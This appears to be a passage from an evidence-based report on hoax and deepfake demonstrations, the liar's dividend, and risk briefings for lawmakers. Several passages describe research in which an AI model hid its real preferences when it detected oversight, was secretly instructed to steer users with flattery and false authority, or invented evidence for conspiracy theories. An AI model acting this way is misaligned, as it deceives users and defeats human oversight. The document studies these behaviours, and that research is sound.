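A better test would include genuine websites. No More Marking's *Can we teach students to spot misinformation?* proposes asking pupils to find the one hoax among four websites, teaching them, and then repeating the test with four new sites. This would measure skill well, because pupils who had only become more suspicious of every site would still have to choose one. For the same reason, it would not detect general distrust. Asking pupils to judge each site separately, without telling them how many are fake, would measure both.

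No More Marking is also sceptical of the checklists that usually follow the reveal. A pupil who looks up Kelvinic University finds a page describing it as fully accredited. The Dutch girl recognised the octopus hoax without a checklist because she knew where octopuses live.

### Students who wrote the hoaxes themselves

T. Mills Kelly, a historian at George Mason University in Virginia, taught a course called Lying About the Past, in which students studied famous hoaxes for half a semester and then released one of their own on the internet. The 2008 class invented a pirate, Edward Owens, who had supposedly robbed boats on the Chesapeake Bay in the 1870s, and a student, Jane Browning, who blogged about discovering him. The students filmed videos and wrote a Wikipedia entry, and a *USA Today* blog picked up the story. Kelly confessed in *You Were Warned* (2008), a post on his blog, Edwired.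 By then, more than 1,200 people had visited the hoax website.

When Kelly taught the course again in 2012, one group invented a serial killer. This time the Wikipedia entries accurately described real murder victims, and the students put the false story on other sites. As Appelbaum (2012) describes in *How the Professor Who Fooled Wikipedia Got Caught by Reddit*, a Reddit user challenged the story 26 minutes after a student posted it. The decisive clue was that the Wikipedia entries were suspiciously new, and other users quickly raised more doubts. They exposed the hoax without finding any error in the entries. They looked at where the story came from and pooled what they noticed, which a person watching a deepfake alone cannot do.

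In *No More Lying About the Past* (2013), Kelly writes that the course achieved its goal of much greater scepticism "with flying colors". He told Marcus (2012), in *Hoax history is bunk but there are truths to be learned*, that students would keep this scepticism for the rest of their lives. These are a teacher's impressions, and Kelly offers no test of what the students could do before and after the course. On the blog he predicted that none of them would look at online information again without "narrowing their eyes a bit", which could describe either better judgment or blanket distrust.

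The students' comments are a little more informative. One wrote that the course had taught her to check her sources and to notice small details that give away a false story. Another described checking census records to make sure the pirate's life contained no anachronisms. Inventing a believable past evidently takes a lot of real research, and this may have been the most useful part of the course. Players of Bad News choose among ready-made false stories and do no such research.

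But the students were not the ones fooled. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, was annoyed by the first hoax, and a commenter using his name compared it to dumping rubbish in a street at night to see whether the residents would clean it up. In The Morning News' *Here There Be Monsters*, the historian Andie Tucher objects that such hoaxes may teach 15 students something but do nothing for the millions who already struggle to tell what is true online. Kelly told Marcus that responses were evenly divided, though one opponent sent a death threat.

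Kelly's class had agreed on ethical limits: their hoaxes would not involve money, medical information or national security. A reader who had fallen for the pirate hoax thought the list left out the most important thing. She advises people at a university on judging online sources, and one method she teaches is to check who else links to a story. The pirate story had reached some readers through people they knew and trusted, so the hoax had worked by abusing that method.

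Another reader had seen Kelly's advance warning and was looking out for the hoax, but never came across the pirate. He became almost certain that a genuine story, about the elderly playwright George Bernard Shaw interviewing a young Saudi mystic, was the fake, even though he respected the blogger who had posted it and would normally have believed her. This is one anecdote, but it is a clear false alarm caused by the warning alone.

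Kelly's department eventually agreed to make the course permanent only if the hoaxes stayed in the classroom. He declined, arguing that an unknown audience gave the project its energy, and the course ended.

### Exercises that stay in the classroom

Other teachers have run versions that fool nobody outside the classroom. In 2024 Axelsson and colleagues reported on 516 Swedish pupils aged 16 to 19 who played Bad News. According to a summary by Seabrooke and colleagues, the pupils' ability to tell true headlines from false ones rose by 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

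The study had no comparison group, and pupils rated the same headlines before and after the game, so even this small gain may have come from seeing the headlines twice. The comparison groups in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's re-analysis improved slightly more than that without playing. The summary gives no figures on whether the Swedish pupils also became more suspicious.

Philippette (2025) designed a set of cards for an exercise at the Belgian university UCLouvain. Each card describes an invented person who posts about AI in democratic government. Participants get one card each and keep it secret. They have 30 minutes to write short posts in character and publish them in a shared online space, using AI if the card allows it. People then comment on the posts while the writers stay out of the discussion. In the "revelation phase", the writers say who they were playing and explain their strategy.

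Four of the eight cards describe people who are careful with facts, including an old-fashioned reporter who checks every claim against two sources and a data journalist who verifies statistics. The others include an influencer who wants clicks, a conspiracy theorist and a teenager who publishes whatever a chatbot writes. This mixture is better than most demonstrations offer, because participants see both reliable and bad posts and learn afterwards which were which. Their cards also tell these three to post repeatedly, so participants can watch careless posts crowd out careful ones.

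The published materials contain no test or results, so the exercise's effect on judgment is an open question. The reveal is also partly scripted. The conspiracy theorist's card ends with a confession that reading people's reactions "made me pause", and the influencer's ends with thanks for the wake-up call. Participants can paste in these lines whatever the comments said, so the lines are not evidence of learning. It would not be difficult to add a test in which participants mark each post as reliable or not before the revelation phase, then do the same with a fresh set of posts the following week.

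### The night Flanders declared independence

On the evening of 13 December 2006, RTBF, the public broadcaster for French-speaking Belgium, interrupted a current affairs programme with a special bulletin. According to Centre Avec (2007), its regular evening newsreader, François De Brigode, told viewers that the hour was grave and that Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of the country, was about to declare independence. Viewers saw nationalists waving flags outside the Flemish parliament and heard that the king had fled. The Mail & Guardian's *Embassies and public duped by Belgian TV hoax* (2006) reported that diplomats as well as the public had believed the bulletin.

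RTBF had spent two years preparing the programme under the codename BBB, for "Bye-Bye Belgium". According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *Flemish Secession Hoax*, the caption "This is fiction" appeared about half an hour into the broadcast, after viewers had swamped the station with phone calls. Anyone who had switched off by then, or had only heard the news from a frightened relative, missed the reveal.

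The calls show that many people were alarmed, but not what share of viewers believed the bulletin or for how long. People who saw through it at once had little reason to phone. The complaints are also poor evidence of whether viewers learned anything, since a viewer could complain about the method and still have thought hard about the country's future.

RTBF staged its hoax to make people think about the possible break-up of Belgium, not to teach them to check sources. In *"Faire réfléchir", un bon projet médiatique*, De Smedt considers whether the programme succeeded as education. He calls his answers conjectures because he and his colleagues had no opportunity to properly survey its educational effects. Any claim that the hoax made Belgians think more carefully therefore rests on impressions, as Kelly's claims about his students do.

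The complaints led the broadcasting regulator, the CSA, to open a file. Some media, above all RTBF, disputed the CSA's authority over journalistic ethics, according to Jongen in *Déontologie et régulation*. The CSA (2007) heard RTBF's managers and De Brigode in June and issued its decision on 4 July. The case concerned RTBF's legal duties, including its contract with the government, so the ruling would not settle whether viewers trusted the news less afterward.

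*Die Spaltung Belgiens als Fernsehfiktion*, a German article on RTBF's hoax broadcast about the division of Belgium, reports that many critics accused the broadcaster of gambling away its own credibility and that of the whole media industry. The article also raises the question of whether a factual programme would have served the purpose better, which is reasonable to ask before staging any hoax.

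### An AI presenter and an AI student

In October 2025 the British broadcaster Channel 4 revealed at the end of a documentary that AI had generated its presenter. The deception was narrower than RTBF's, because an invented presenter can still report real events. Viewers learned that they could watch an artificial person for a whole programme without being told. Whether this improved their judgment depends on how they judged the next presenter they saw, who was most likely human, and audience figures and press reaction would not show that.

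In the most recent of these hoaxes, in August 2026, Olivia Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted 21 TikTok videos of "Janie", an AI-generated student trying to join a sorority (a women's social club) at the University of Alabama. Many people go online every year to follow the real competition for places. The videos cost around $100 to make and drew more than a million views in a week. In the last video, Moore revealed that Janie was fake. Burba (2026) interviewed Moore about the results in *A Fake Sorority Hopeful Took Over RushTok*.

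Most regular viewers already knew that Janie was AI. At first many wished her luck, but a few noticed a sixth finger in one frame and a dresser that went from five drawers to three. Moore says the commenters had agreed that she was AI by about the third day. The year before, a cruder character had kept commenters arguing until the end. Moore takes this as a sign that young people have learned a lot about spotting AI in a year. She may be right, but she deliberately made Janie look slightly out of place and dropped hints, and she admits that she could have removed some of the visible flaws with more time. She also did not count how often commenters accused real students of being AI, which would show whether they had become better at telling the difference or more suspicious.

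Moore also tracked the mood of the comments, which was warm at first, fell sharply when people worked out the truth, and then recovered. Reactions to the reveal were surprisingly positive over the first 20,000 to 30,000 views, which came mostly from people who had followed the story. They became much more negative once the video reached a wider audience. Moore's explanation is that followers had enjoyed being in on the joke.

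A simpler possibility is that those who minded had left before the reveal, since some viewers said they would block the account as soon as they realised that Janie was fake. Comments also come only from people who care enough to write them. And as an investor in AI products, Moore has some interest in finding that audiences accept them. Her observations are a useful record of how a hoax unfolds in public, but they describe whether people liked it, not whether they learned from it.

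### What a trusted source stands to lose

The usual advice to check whether a reliable outlet has carried a story didn't work against RTBF's hoax, because the reliable outlet had invented the news. Janie's viewers lost very little by comparison, since they had never used her account to check whether anything else was true.

For example, suppose a viewer hears a startling claim, gives it a 1% chance of being true, and checks the national broadcaster. They think it would report 90% of such events that happened and one in 1,000 that didn't. A hoax then raises the second estimate to one in 100. By comparison, suppose a stranger's post is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, until a hoax makes it worthless as evidence.

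| Who reports the startling claim | Chance that it is true, before the hoax | Chance that it is true, after the hoax |
|---|---|---|
| National broadcaster | 90% | 48% |
| Stranger | 2% | 1% |

Before the hoax, the broadcaster's report would make a viewer nearly certain that a surprising claim was true. Afterwards, the viewer would think it only about 50% likely. If the claim had already seemed 50% likely before the report, the report would still raise that to about 99%, even after the hoax. The loss of trust therefore mainly affects surprising news, such as a disaster or a coup, when people most need a source they can believe.

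The assumed tenfold rise in suspicion is probably too large for a single hoax that the broadcaster admits within the hour. Viewers may also limit their suspicion to the incident, as Epley and Huff's volunteers did when they became warier of experiments but not of psychologists. But deception is common in psychology experiments, whereas RTBF's viewers had no reason to expect it from the news.

There is little evidence from actual media hoaxes. In 1874 the *New York Herald* reported that wild animals had escaped from the Central Park Zoo, and admitted in the last paragraph that it had made the story up. The Morning News notes that the *Herald* reported no fall in circulation afterwards. That is mildly reassuring, but it was the newspaper's own account, and people can keep buying a paper they trust a little less, as readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung did.

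Teachers are in a similar position to broadcasters because pupils rely on them to say which sources are sound. A teacher who tricks a class therefore has to convince pupils that the trick was an exception. Announcing beforehand that one item in the coming weeks will be false would be more honest and would give pupils a reason to check. But a warning with no end date can make genuine items look like the hoax, as the reader who doubted the Shaw story found. The teacher would need to set an end date, let pupils ask about anything they suspect, and answer each time, including when the item was real.

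## Politicians who call real footage fake

The reader who mistook the Shaw story for Kelly's hoax did so without encouragement, but a politician caught on camera has a strong motive to encourage that kind of mistake. In *Deep Fakes*, a law review article on the technology's harms, Chesney and Citron (2019) named the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. They predicted that teaching the public about deepfakes would increase this dividend, which would be an unwanted side effect of demonstrations.

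### The original argument

Chesney and Citron point out that some of the most dangerous lies are denials. Deepfakes help people deny the truth in two ways. An accused person can make a fake recording that contradicts the accusation, but risks being exposed. They can also claim that the genuine recording is fake, which takes no technical skill.

The second kind of denial works only if listeners know that convincing fakes exist. As people learn about them, they become readier to doubt recordings, including real ones, and a guilty person can exploit that doubt. Chesney and Citron conclude that the liar's dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. They add that existing distrust of the news makes such denials easier, and that the denials give an excuse to supporters who would rather not believe an accusation.

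The argument assumes that education makes people doubt real and fake recordings alike. Geissler and colleagues found that some lessons about images have this effect and others don't. People who can recognise genuine footage should be harder to convince that it is fake, so the prediction may hold for a bare warning but not for a good lesson. Chesney and Citron also had no experiments to base their prediction on.

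### Denials of text and of video

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran the first experiments on the idea, with 15,287 American adults in five studies between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each main party, had said something offensive. Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds, and others read a transcript of it.

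Some participants then read a response from the politician, which the researchers had invented. One version called the story false or a deepfake and said that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". Another blamed political opponents. A comparison group read no response. Participants then said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each denial raised support in the two studies that used both text and video.

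| Denial | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can't know what's true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Blaming opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

Denials of the written reports helped the politicians. In the first study, 44% of people who read about a scandal with no response from the politician said they would withhold their support, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Even voters from the opposing party became somewhat more favourable. In the last study, denials lowered the share who believed the politician had made the remark from 44% to about 35%.

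Fewer than half believed a true report even when nobody had denied it. The researchers had removed most clues about which outlet the story came from, so people had less reason to trust it over a denial than if it had appeared in a named newspaper.

Claims that a video was a deepfake mostly failed. Each group had roughly 400 to 700 people, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but it would have been smaller than the benefit against text. Schiff and colleagues suggest that growing awareness of deepfakes may explain the one success. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first study to 8% in the later one. But the denial about not knowing what's true, which appeals most directly to this awareness, still had no significant effect. The researchers tested the successful denial, a partisan one, just after the 2022 congressional elections, when party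 loyalty was probably high. They had also switched to a different survey company.

Another of the five studies raises a more basic doubt about the theory. Schiff and colleagues compared the "you can't know what's true" response with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. It beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its 0.06 advantage over the plain denial was not significant. Politicians were denying true stories long before deepfakes, and these results don't show that mentioning fakes helps them much more than a plain denial does. The researchers note that an atmosphere of distrust may also have made plain denials more effective, which their design could not detect.

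### A slurred speech blamed on AI

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) describe an experiment they ran in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians, a Texas Republican or a Connecticut Democrat, slurring and pausing during a speech. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

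| Average rating | Politician claimed a deepfake | Politician apologised |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, Texas (1–7) | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, Connecticut (1–7) | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video technically manipulated, Texas (1–7) | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video technically manipulated, Connecticut (1–7) | 4.12 | 3.32 |
| Trust in media, Texas (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.15 |
| Trust in media, Connecticut (1–5) | 2.94 | 2.94 |

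Viewers rated the politicians who lied as better leaders, by about one standard deviation, and were more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. Trust in media did not differ significantly between the two groups, although people who thought the video had been manipulated tended to trust the media a little less (a correlation of −0.20).

This dividend is large, about ten times the advantage over an apology that Schiff and colleagues found for text. But doubt about the video explains only a small part of it. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that the lie raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points in total, of which 0.20 points came through the belief that the video was manipulated. Most of the rest probably reflects the harm done by apologising, since an apology confirmed that the politician had been drunk at work and viewers marked the politician down for it. Politicians who lied got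 ratings near the middle of the scale, as one might expect for a stranger viewers had no firm opinion about. Because the experiment had no group that read no statement, it can't separate the benefit of lying from the penalty for admitting the truth.

The manipulation ratings are also worrying because people who read the Texas politician's apology still gave the video an average of 4.09, where 4 means undecided, even though the person in it had told them it was real. The question included a definition of deepfakes, which may have suggested the idea to them.

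Several things may explain why video offered less protection here than in the American studies. Public discussion of deepfakes had grown by 2024, and the fakes had improved. Grohmann and colleagues also note that participants had found half of the American clips somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe things they have come across before. Their own participants did not know the politicians, had no party loyalty to them and could not vote for them, so they had little reason to resist the lie. It may also be easier to imagine someone faking slurred speech than an offensive remark.

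Both sets of experiments predate the strongest current video generators. Xue and colleagues found that people now often mistake genuine clips for AI ones, so a false claim that a video is a deepfake is probably more believable today than when either team collected its data.

### Real recordings that people refused to believe

In September 2025 a video showed somebody throwing a bag from an upstairs window of the White House. Bennett (2025) reports in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* that an official told *TIME* it was a contractor doing routine maintenance. Hours later, President Trump told reporters that the video was "probably AI-generated" and that the windows don't open. Newsday reports that he also said, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." Little was at stake, and Trump may simply have been mistaken, but that remark describes the tactic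 of dismissing damaging footage as AI-generated.

Lawyers have also tried calling real footage fake. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, describes a criminal defendant's lawyer who claimed the prosecution's evidence was deepfaked, and Tesla lawyers who argued that Elon Musk's past remarks on self-driving cars could be deepfakes.

The public can also reject genuine footage that the person in it has not called fake. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, describes how people used his own videos as evidence. After he gave a televised briefing on 12 March, they shared a frame in which he seemed to have six fingers. He then posted a video from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands, but people objected that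 his coffee should have spilled.

Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*, reports that one post about Netanyahu's apparent sixth finger drew nearly five million views. The extra finger was a trick of the light on his palm. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times across six platforms in nine days, though that count must include people mocking or correcting the rumour, and nobody measured how many believed it.

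An extra finger is the kind of cue that demonstrations teach people to look for. This cue now catches few fakes, but it can still lead people to reject a real video that looks odd. Someone who has learned it can make this mistake without distrusting media in general. It is not known where the people who posted about Netanyahu's hand learned the cue.

During Sudan's civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had generated a leaked recording of him and two others. Investigations found the recording authentic. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 popular comments on Ardol's statement and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of it and 1.9% expressed trust. The most common objection was that AI could not have produced the overlapping voices and private jokes. That objection was reasonable in July 2023, but it will persuade fewer people as voice generators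 improve.

Hemedti, the leader of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, faced much more doubt. Supporters of the opposing army claimed that he was dead and that videos of him were fakes. In a survey by the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, 378 people said they had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour, and 47.4% of them disbelieved it or were unsure. Mohamed argues that people judged recordings largely by what they wanted to be true. When a fake recording of the army's commander circulated, most commenters rejected it too, but only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. Comments on X poorly represent a country at war, so the contrast between the cases matters more than the percentages.

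### Whether a demonstration would help the liar

No published experiment appears to have put people through a demonstration and then shown them a genuine clip with a false denial. Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, inoculated people but then showed them a political deepfake, not a genuine clip. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, covered the second part by studying the longer-term effect of attaching deepfake and misinformation labels to an authentic speech. Grohmann and colleagues leave the role of viewers' existing scepticism to future research. The closest evidence comes from Ternovski and colleagues, whose warning made people doubt a real clip of Mitt Romney, but no politician had denied that the clip was real.

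The link is still an inference, but simple arithmetic shows how it would work. Suppose a viewer assumes that politicians always deny fake recordings and deny genuine ones half the time. A denial is then twice as likely if the recording is fake, so it doubles the viewer's odds of a fake. If a second, independent recording is 50 times as likely to turn up when the event really happened, finding one multiplies the odds that it happened by 50.

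| Viewer's initial chance that a genuine clip is fake | After the politician's denial | After the denial and a second recording |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 46% | 1.7% |

If a demonstration raises a viewer's initial doubt from 5% to 10%, the denial adds about eight percentage points of doubt instead of five. This is the mechanism Chesney and Citron had in mind, and on these assumptions its effect is modest unless the viewer was already very doubtful.

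A demonstration can help politicians dismiss real footage as fake only if it makes people doubt genuine material, and only some demonstrations do. Tulin and colleagues found a small and uncertain increase in that doubt.

The doubt a demonstration creates must also last until a scandal breaks, which could be months later, and the doubt that Hoes and colleagues measured faded much sooner. This fading offers limited protection, because a politician who says that nobody can tell what's real any more is giving the audience a fresh warning. The denial may itself remind people of deepfakes, which more than nine in ten Americans in the late 2022 study had already heard of, so one more demonstration may add very little.

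Finally, the particular denial must give viewers a reason to doubt the footage. If a viewer expects a politician to deny everything, they learn nothing from another denial, and the second column of the table would match the first. That may be part of why Ardol's statement failed, since many commenters cited his reputation. Hemedti's case suggests that people doubt footage most easily when they already want it to be false. In Schiff and colleagues' text experiments, blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among the politician's own party and 0.17 among the other side, so loyalty matters but isn't required.

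Researchers could test the whole chain by randomly assigning people to a demonstration or to nothing, then showing them a genuine scandal video a few weeks later, with or without a denial. They would then compare whether the denial helps the politician more among people who saw the demonstration. The test would need to be large. Grohmann and colleagues calculated that they needed 200 people to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.4 between two effects takes about 800 people, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 12,800.

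### Evidence that defeats a false denial

In the table, a second recording reduces doubt to under 2% even for the viewer who began at 30%, because a faker would have to fake both clips. In the White House case, the second source was the president's staff, who had already explained the video. Hany Farid, a forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, also found the video's shadows physically consistent.

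Netanyahu's own follow-up videos were much weaker evidence, since anyone who thought his office was faking videos of him would expect it to release more. The coffee shop's photographs of the visit were better. Tuquero also compared the interior in Netanyahu's video with footage that a design firm had posted six months earlier, and the beams and shelves matched. The firm could not have made that footage to support Netanyahu, because the rumour did not exist yet.

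AI detectors can make matters worse, because a viewer who wants to doubt a video can usually find one that labels it fake. One tool labelled the coffee shop video 96.9% AI-generated, and conspiracy theorists shared the result. A forensics company found no sign of manipulation, while two university researchers got mixed results.

Provenance records could help more if cameras signed files as they recorded and anyone could check for later changes. A politician would then find it hard to dismiss footage with a valid record as a deepfake. Chesney and Citron cautioned in 2019 that such systems would have limited use until the large platforms adopted them, perhaps by requiring a record for posting. Current efforts often concentrate on labelling AI-made images, which does little to verify genuine ones. The leaked phone recordings behind many scandals are also unlikely to carry a record.

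Fact-checking the denial is another option. In one study, Schiff and colleagues followed the politician's claim with a statement rejecting it, and the gain in support disappeared. That gain was only 0.08 standard deviations, so this is weak evidence. In their 2024 commentary on these results, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, they recommend that people look for other forms of evidence and competing sources when a politician calls something misinformation. They also acknowledge that raising awareness of deepfakes can add to distrust.

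A politician can call real footage fake in one sentence, but checking the footage takes time that many viewers don't have. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026), calls verifying everything "incredibly exhausting". Journalists and fact-checkers will therefore have to do most of the checking, and their findings help only people who are willing to believe them.

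## Demonstrations of AI risk for lawmakers and the public

Campaigners on AI risk try to prepare people before a dispute arises by showing them what AI can do, whereas fact-checkers examine a video after people have begun arguing about it. The campaigners' audiences often include the officials and lawmakers who might regulate AI.

### What audiences see

Two software engineers, Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, started the Californian nonprofit CivAI in 2023. It has since given more than 100 briefings to government bodies and civil society groups. The reporter Ian Krietzberg described one that targeted him in the Hermiston Herald's *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo* (2024). Hansen pasted in a link to Krietzberg's LinkedIn profile, and 30 seconds later the software had produced an email serving him with a subpoena in a fake case about a real colleague. A link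 in the signature led to an imitation of LinkedIn built to steal passwords. Using only his profile photograph, the software generated pictures of him playing the piano and sitting behind bars. It made a passable clone of his voice from an old YouTube interview. Finally, it wrote a fake New York Times article in which he had won a triathlon, and added rumours of doping without being prompted.

In May 2025 CivAI gave a similar presentation to legislative staff in Sacramento. According to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, state legislator Josh Lowenthal let CivAI clone his voice and image for it. The presentation also included invented news stories about polling stations closing because of threats.

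The Deepfake Sandbox is a free public website where people can make a deepfake of themselves in seconds and then read about the risks. CivAI shows its cyberattack demonstrations only to organisations it has approved, to prevent misuse.

In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, held an exhibition for congressional staff. MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, describes two exhibits by its members in *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025*. The first was a system that collects public information about businesses, phones them and holds a time-wasting conversation in a synthetic voice. The students played recordings of calls to businesses that had volunteered. The second, on AI deception, drew on research in which an AI model hid its real preferences when it detected human oversight.

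In one of the best-known demonstrations in Congress, which took less than a minute, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a May 2023 hearing on AI by playing a recording that sounded like him making introductory remarks. He then told the room that software trained on his speeches had produced the voice and that ChatGPT had written the words.

Of these, only Blumenthal's clone fully fit the pattern of fooling an audience and then revealing the trick. CivAI's audiences know that they will see fakes, and the staff who listened to the students' recordings knew beforehand that they were fake. Those sessions are closer to the warnings and explainer videos that researchers have tested, but much more vivid and personal.

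### "Show not tell"

Hansen told Krietzberg that CivAI wants to "show not tell" as much as possible. He said policymakers have heard about AI fraud "a bajillion times", but it affects them differently when they are the target and can watch it happen. CivAI calls its demonstrations "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible" evidence because people can try the software themselves.

Krietzberg's reaction supports Hansen. He had written about AI for months and learned nothing new from the session, yet he stared at the screen in awe and worried about his younger cousins. Advertising research by Sagarin and colleagues also gives Hansen some support, since people resisted deceptive advertisements most after seeing proof that they themselves were vulnerable.

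Sagarin and colleagues showed people that a false expert had fooled them, but CivAI's sessions demonstrate a different vulnerability. People who watch a clone of themselves learn that a criminal could impersonate them. The clone can hardly fool them, because they know what they have and haven't said. They could leave afraid of being impersonated and still confident that they would notice a clone of somebody else.

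The claim to be incontrovertible is fair when it comes to whether software can copy a voice, since nobody who has just heard it speak in their own voice can doubt that. But the session provides no evidence about how often criminals clone voices or how many people fall for it. Krietzberg noticed that the pictures and the article were unconvincing under a little scrutiny, though fakes have improved a great deal since early 2024.

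No published evaluation appears to have measured what audiences learned from these demonstrations or did afterwards. The evidence is testimonials, mostly from people who took part. Lowenthal called the presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers", but he is a technology entrepreneur who sat on the privacy committee and had volunteered to be cloned. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, told Pluribus News that more people now say they "really get it", but he was giving the demonstration himself. MAIA describes its exhibits in detail but reports no measurements of their effect.

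It is also unclear what would count as success in such an evaluation. Lawmakers have to judge how serious a risk is and which rules would reduce it, but they seldom have to decide whether a particular clip is genuine. Hiregowdara hopes that their decisions will reflect the technology's present state, and a demonstration can help them estimate how quick and cheap it is to make a fake. It could also mislead them about how people use fakes. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, which analyses a database of political deepfakes, found that most were not intended to mislead. Some were satire, some promoted a candidate, and some were meant to teach viewers about deepfakes. Staff who had seen only malicious examples would probably overestimate how many are meant to deceive.

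A striking video may also mislead lawmakers about where the danger lies. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) presented invented political scandals to 443 people as homemade deepfakes, synthetic audio or plain text. The deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases reduced reported voting intention by up to 20%. But they were not consistently more effective than the text, so a law that dealt only with video would miss much of the problem.

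### An AI that manipulates its users

Hearing a cloned voice may lead people to doubt recordings, while the students' exhibit on deception gives them a reason to doubt the AI systems they use. A demonstration could damage one kind of trust without affecting the other. For example, someone might stop believing videos and still take a chatbot's financial advice.

The closest experiment on the second kind comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 488 Americans asked an AI model for advice on a topic such as how far to trust companies with their data. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to steer each person towards a harmful view, using tactics such as flattery and false authority. About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the model's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative.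 It then labelled manipulative replies and let participants see which phrases were involved and what hidden aim they might serve. The other participants learned of the manipulation only after the conversation, when the researchers told everyone.

| | Learned only at the end | Saw warnings during the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the harmful view (0–100 scale) | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
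| Trust that this AI had good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Intention to act on its advice, before the final reveal (1–7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |
| Intention to act on its advice, after the final reveal (1–7) | 3.63 | 2.81 |
| Belief that AI assistants are honest about their aims, before and after the study (1–7) | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| Belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind, before and after (1–7) | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |

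The warnings prevented 78% of the change in belief. They also lowered trust in the model's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, a large effect. This looks like good judgment, since the model was trying to manipulate people. But every participant talked to the same manipulative model, so the experiment can't show whether people learned to tell manipulative chatbots from honest ones or would distrust any chatbot that carries such a warning.

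False alarms would also be a practical problem. DISARM could label the tactics accurately because the researchers had the model write down its plan before each reply. Without that plan, the labels would have to come from the text alone. When two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. An interface that relied on that classifier would put warnings on many replies that didn't use the tactics.

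Both groups ended the study with less trust in AI assistants in general. The fall was significant on every question, except for one question in the group that learned only at the end. Smith and colleagues attribute the fall to meeting a manipulative AI. That is plausible, but the study had no group that met an honest AI, so they can't rule out that people answer differently the second time. If the manipulative AI was the cause, some of the new doubt is probably excessive, because a chatbot rigged by researchers is weak evidence about ordinary assistants. Some of it may be healthy, as people also became less comfortable acting on AI advice without checking it.

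After everyone knew the truth, people who had learned it only at the end were still 0.82 points more willing to act on the advice than people who had seen the warnings. A conversation of seven to ten messages without warnings seems to have left a favourable impression that the reveal only partly removed.

### People whom an AI had persuaded of a conspiracy

A more thorough reveal can do better, at least for a particular false belief. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they allowed it to invent evidence.

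In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1. The misled participants then read a notice that the model might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

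This doesn't show that people became better judges of conspiracy theories. About 91% of the theories they had chosen were false, so simply doubting every theory more would have looked like an improvement. The researchers also didn't contact people again to see whether the correction lasted.

Participants reported their trust in AI before and after the first conversation, but not after the reveal, so the experiment can't show directly how trust changed once they learned the truth. After the first conversation, trust had risen in both groups, and slightly more among those the model had misled (by 0.52 points on a 7-point scale, against 0.37). Participants then read a notice that an AI might have misled them, talked to another AI, and changed their minds a great deal. If they had concluded that no AI deserves belief, the second conversation should have had little effect. The notice itself may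 have contributed to this change, so this is only indirect evidence against blanket distrust of AI.

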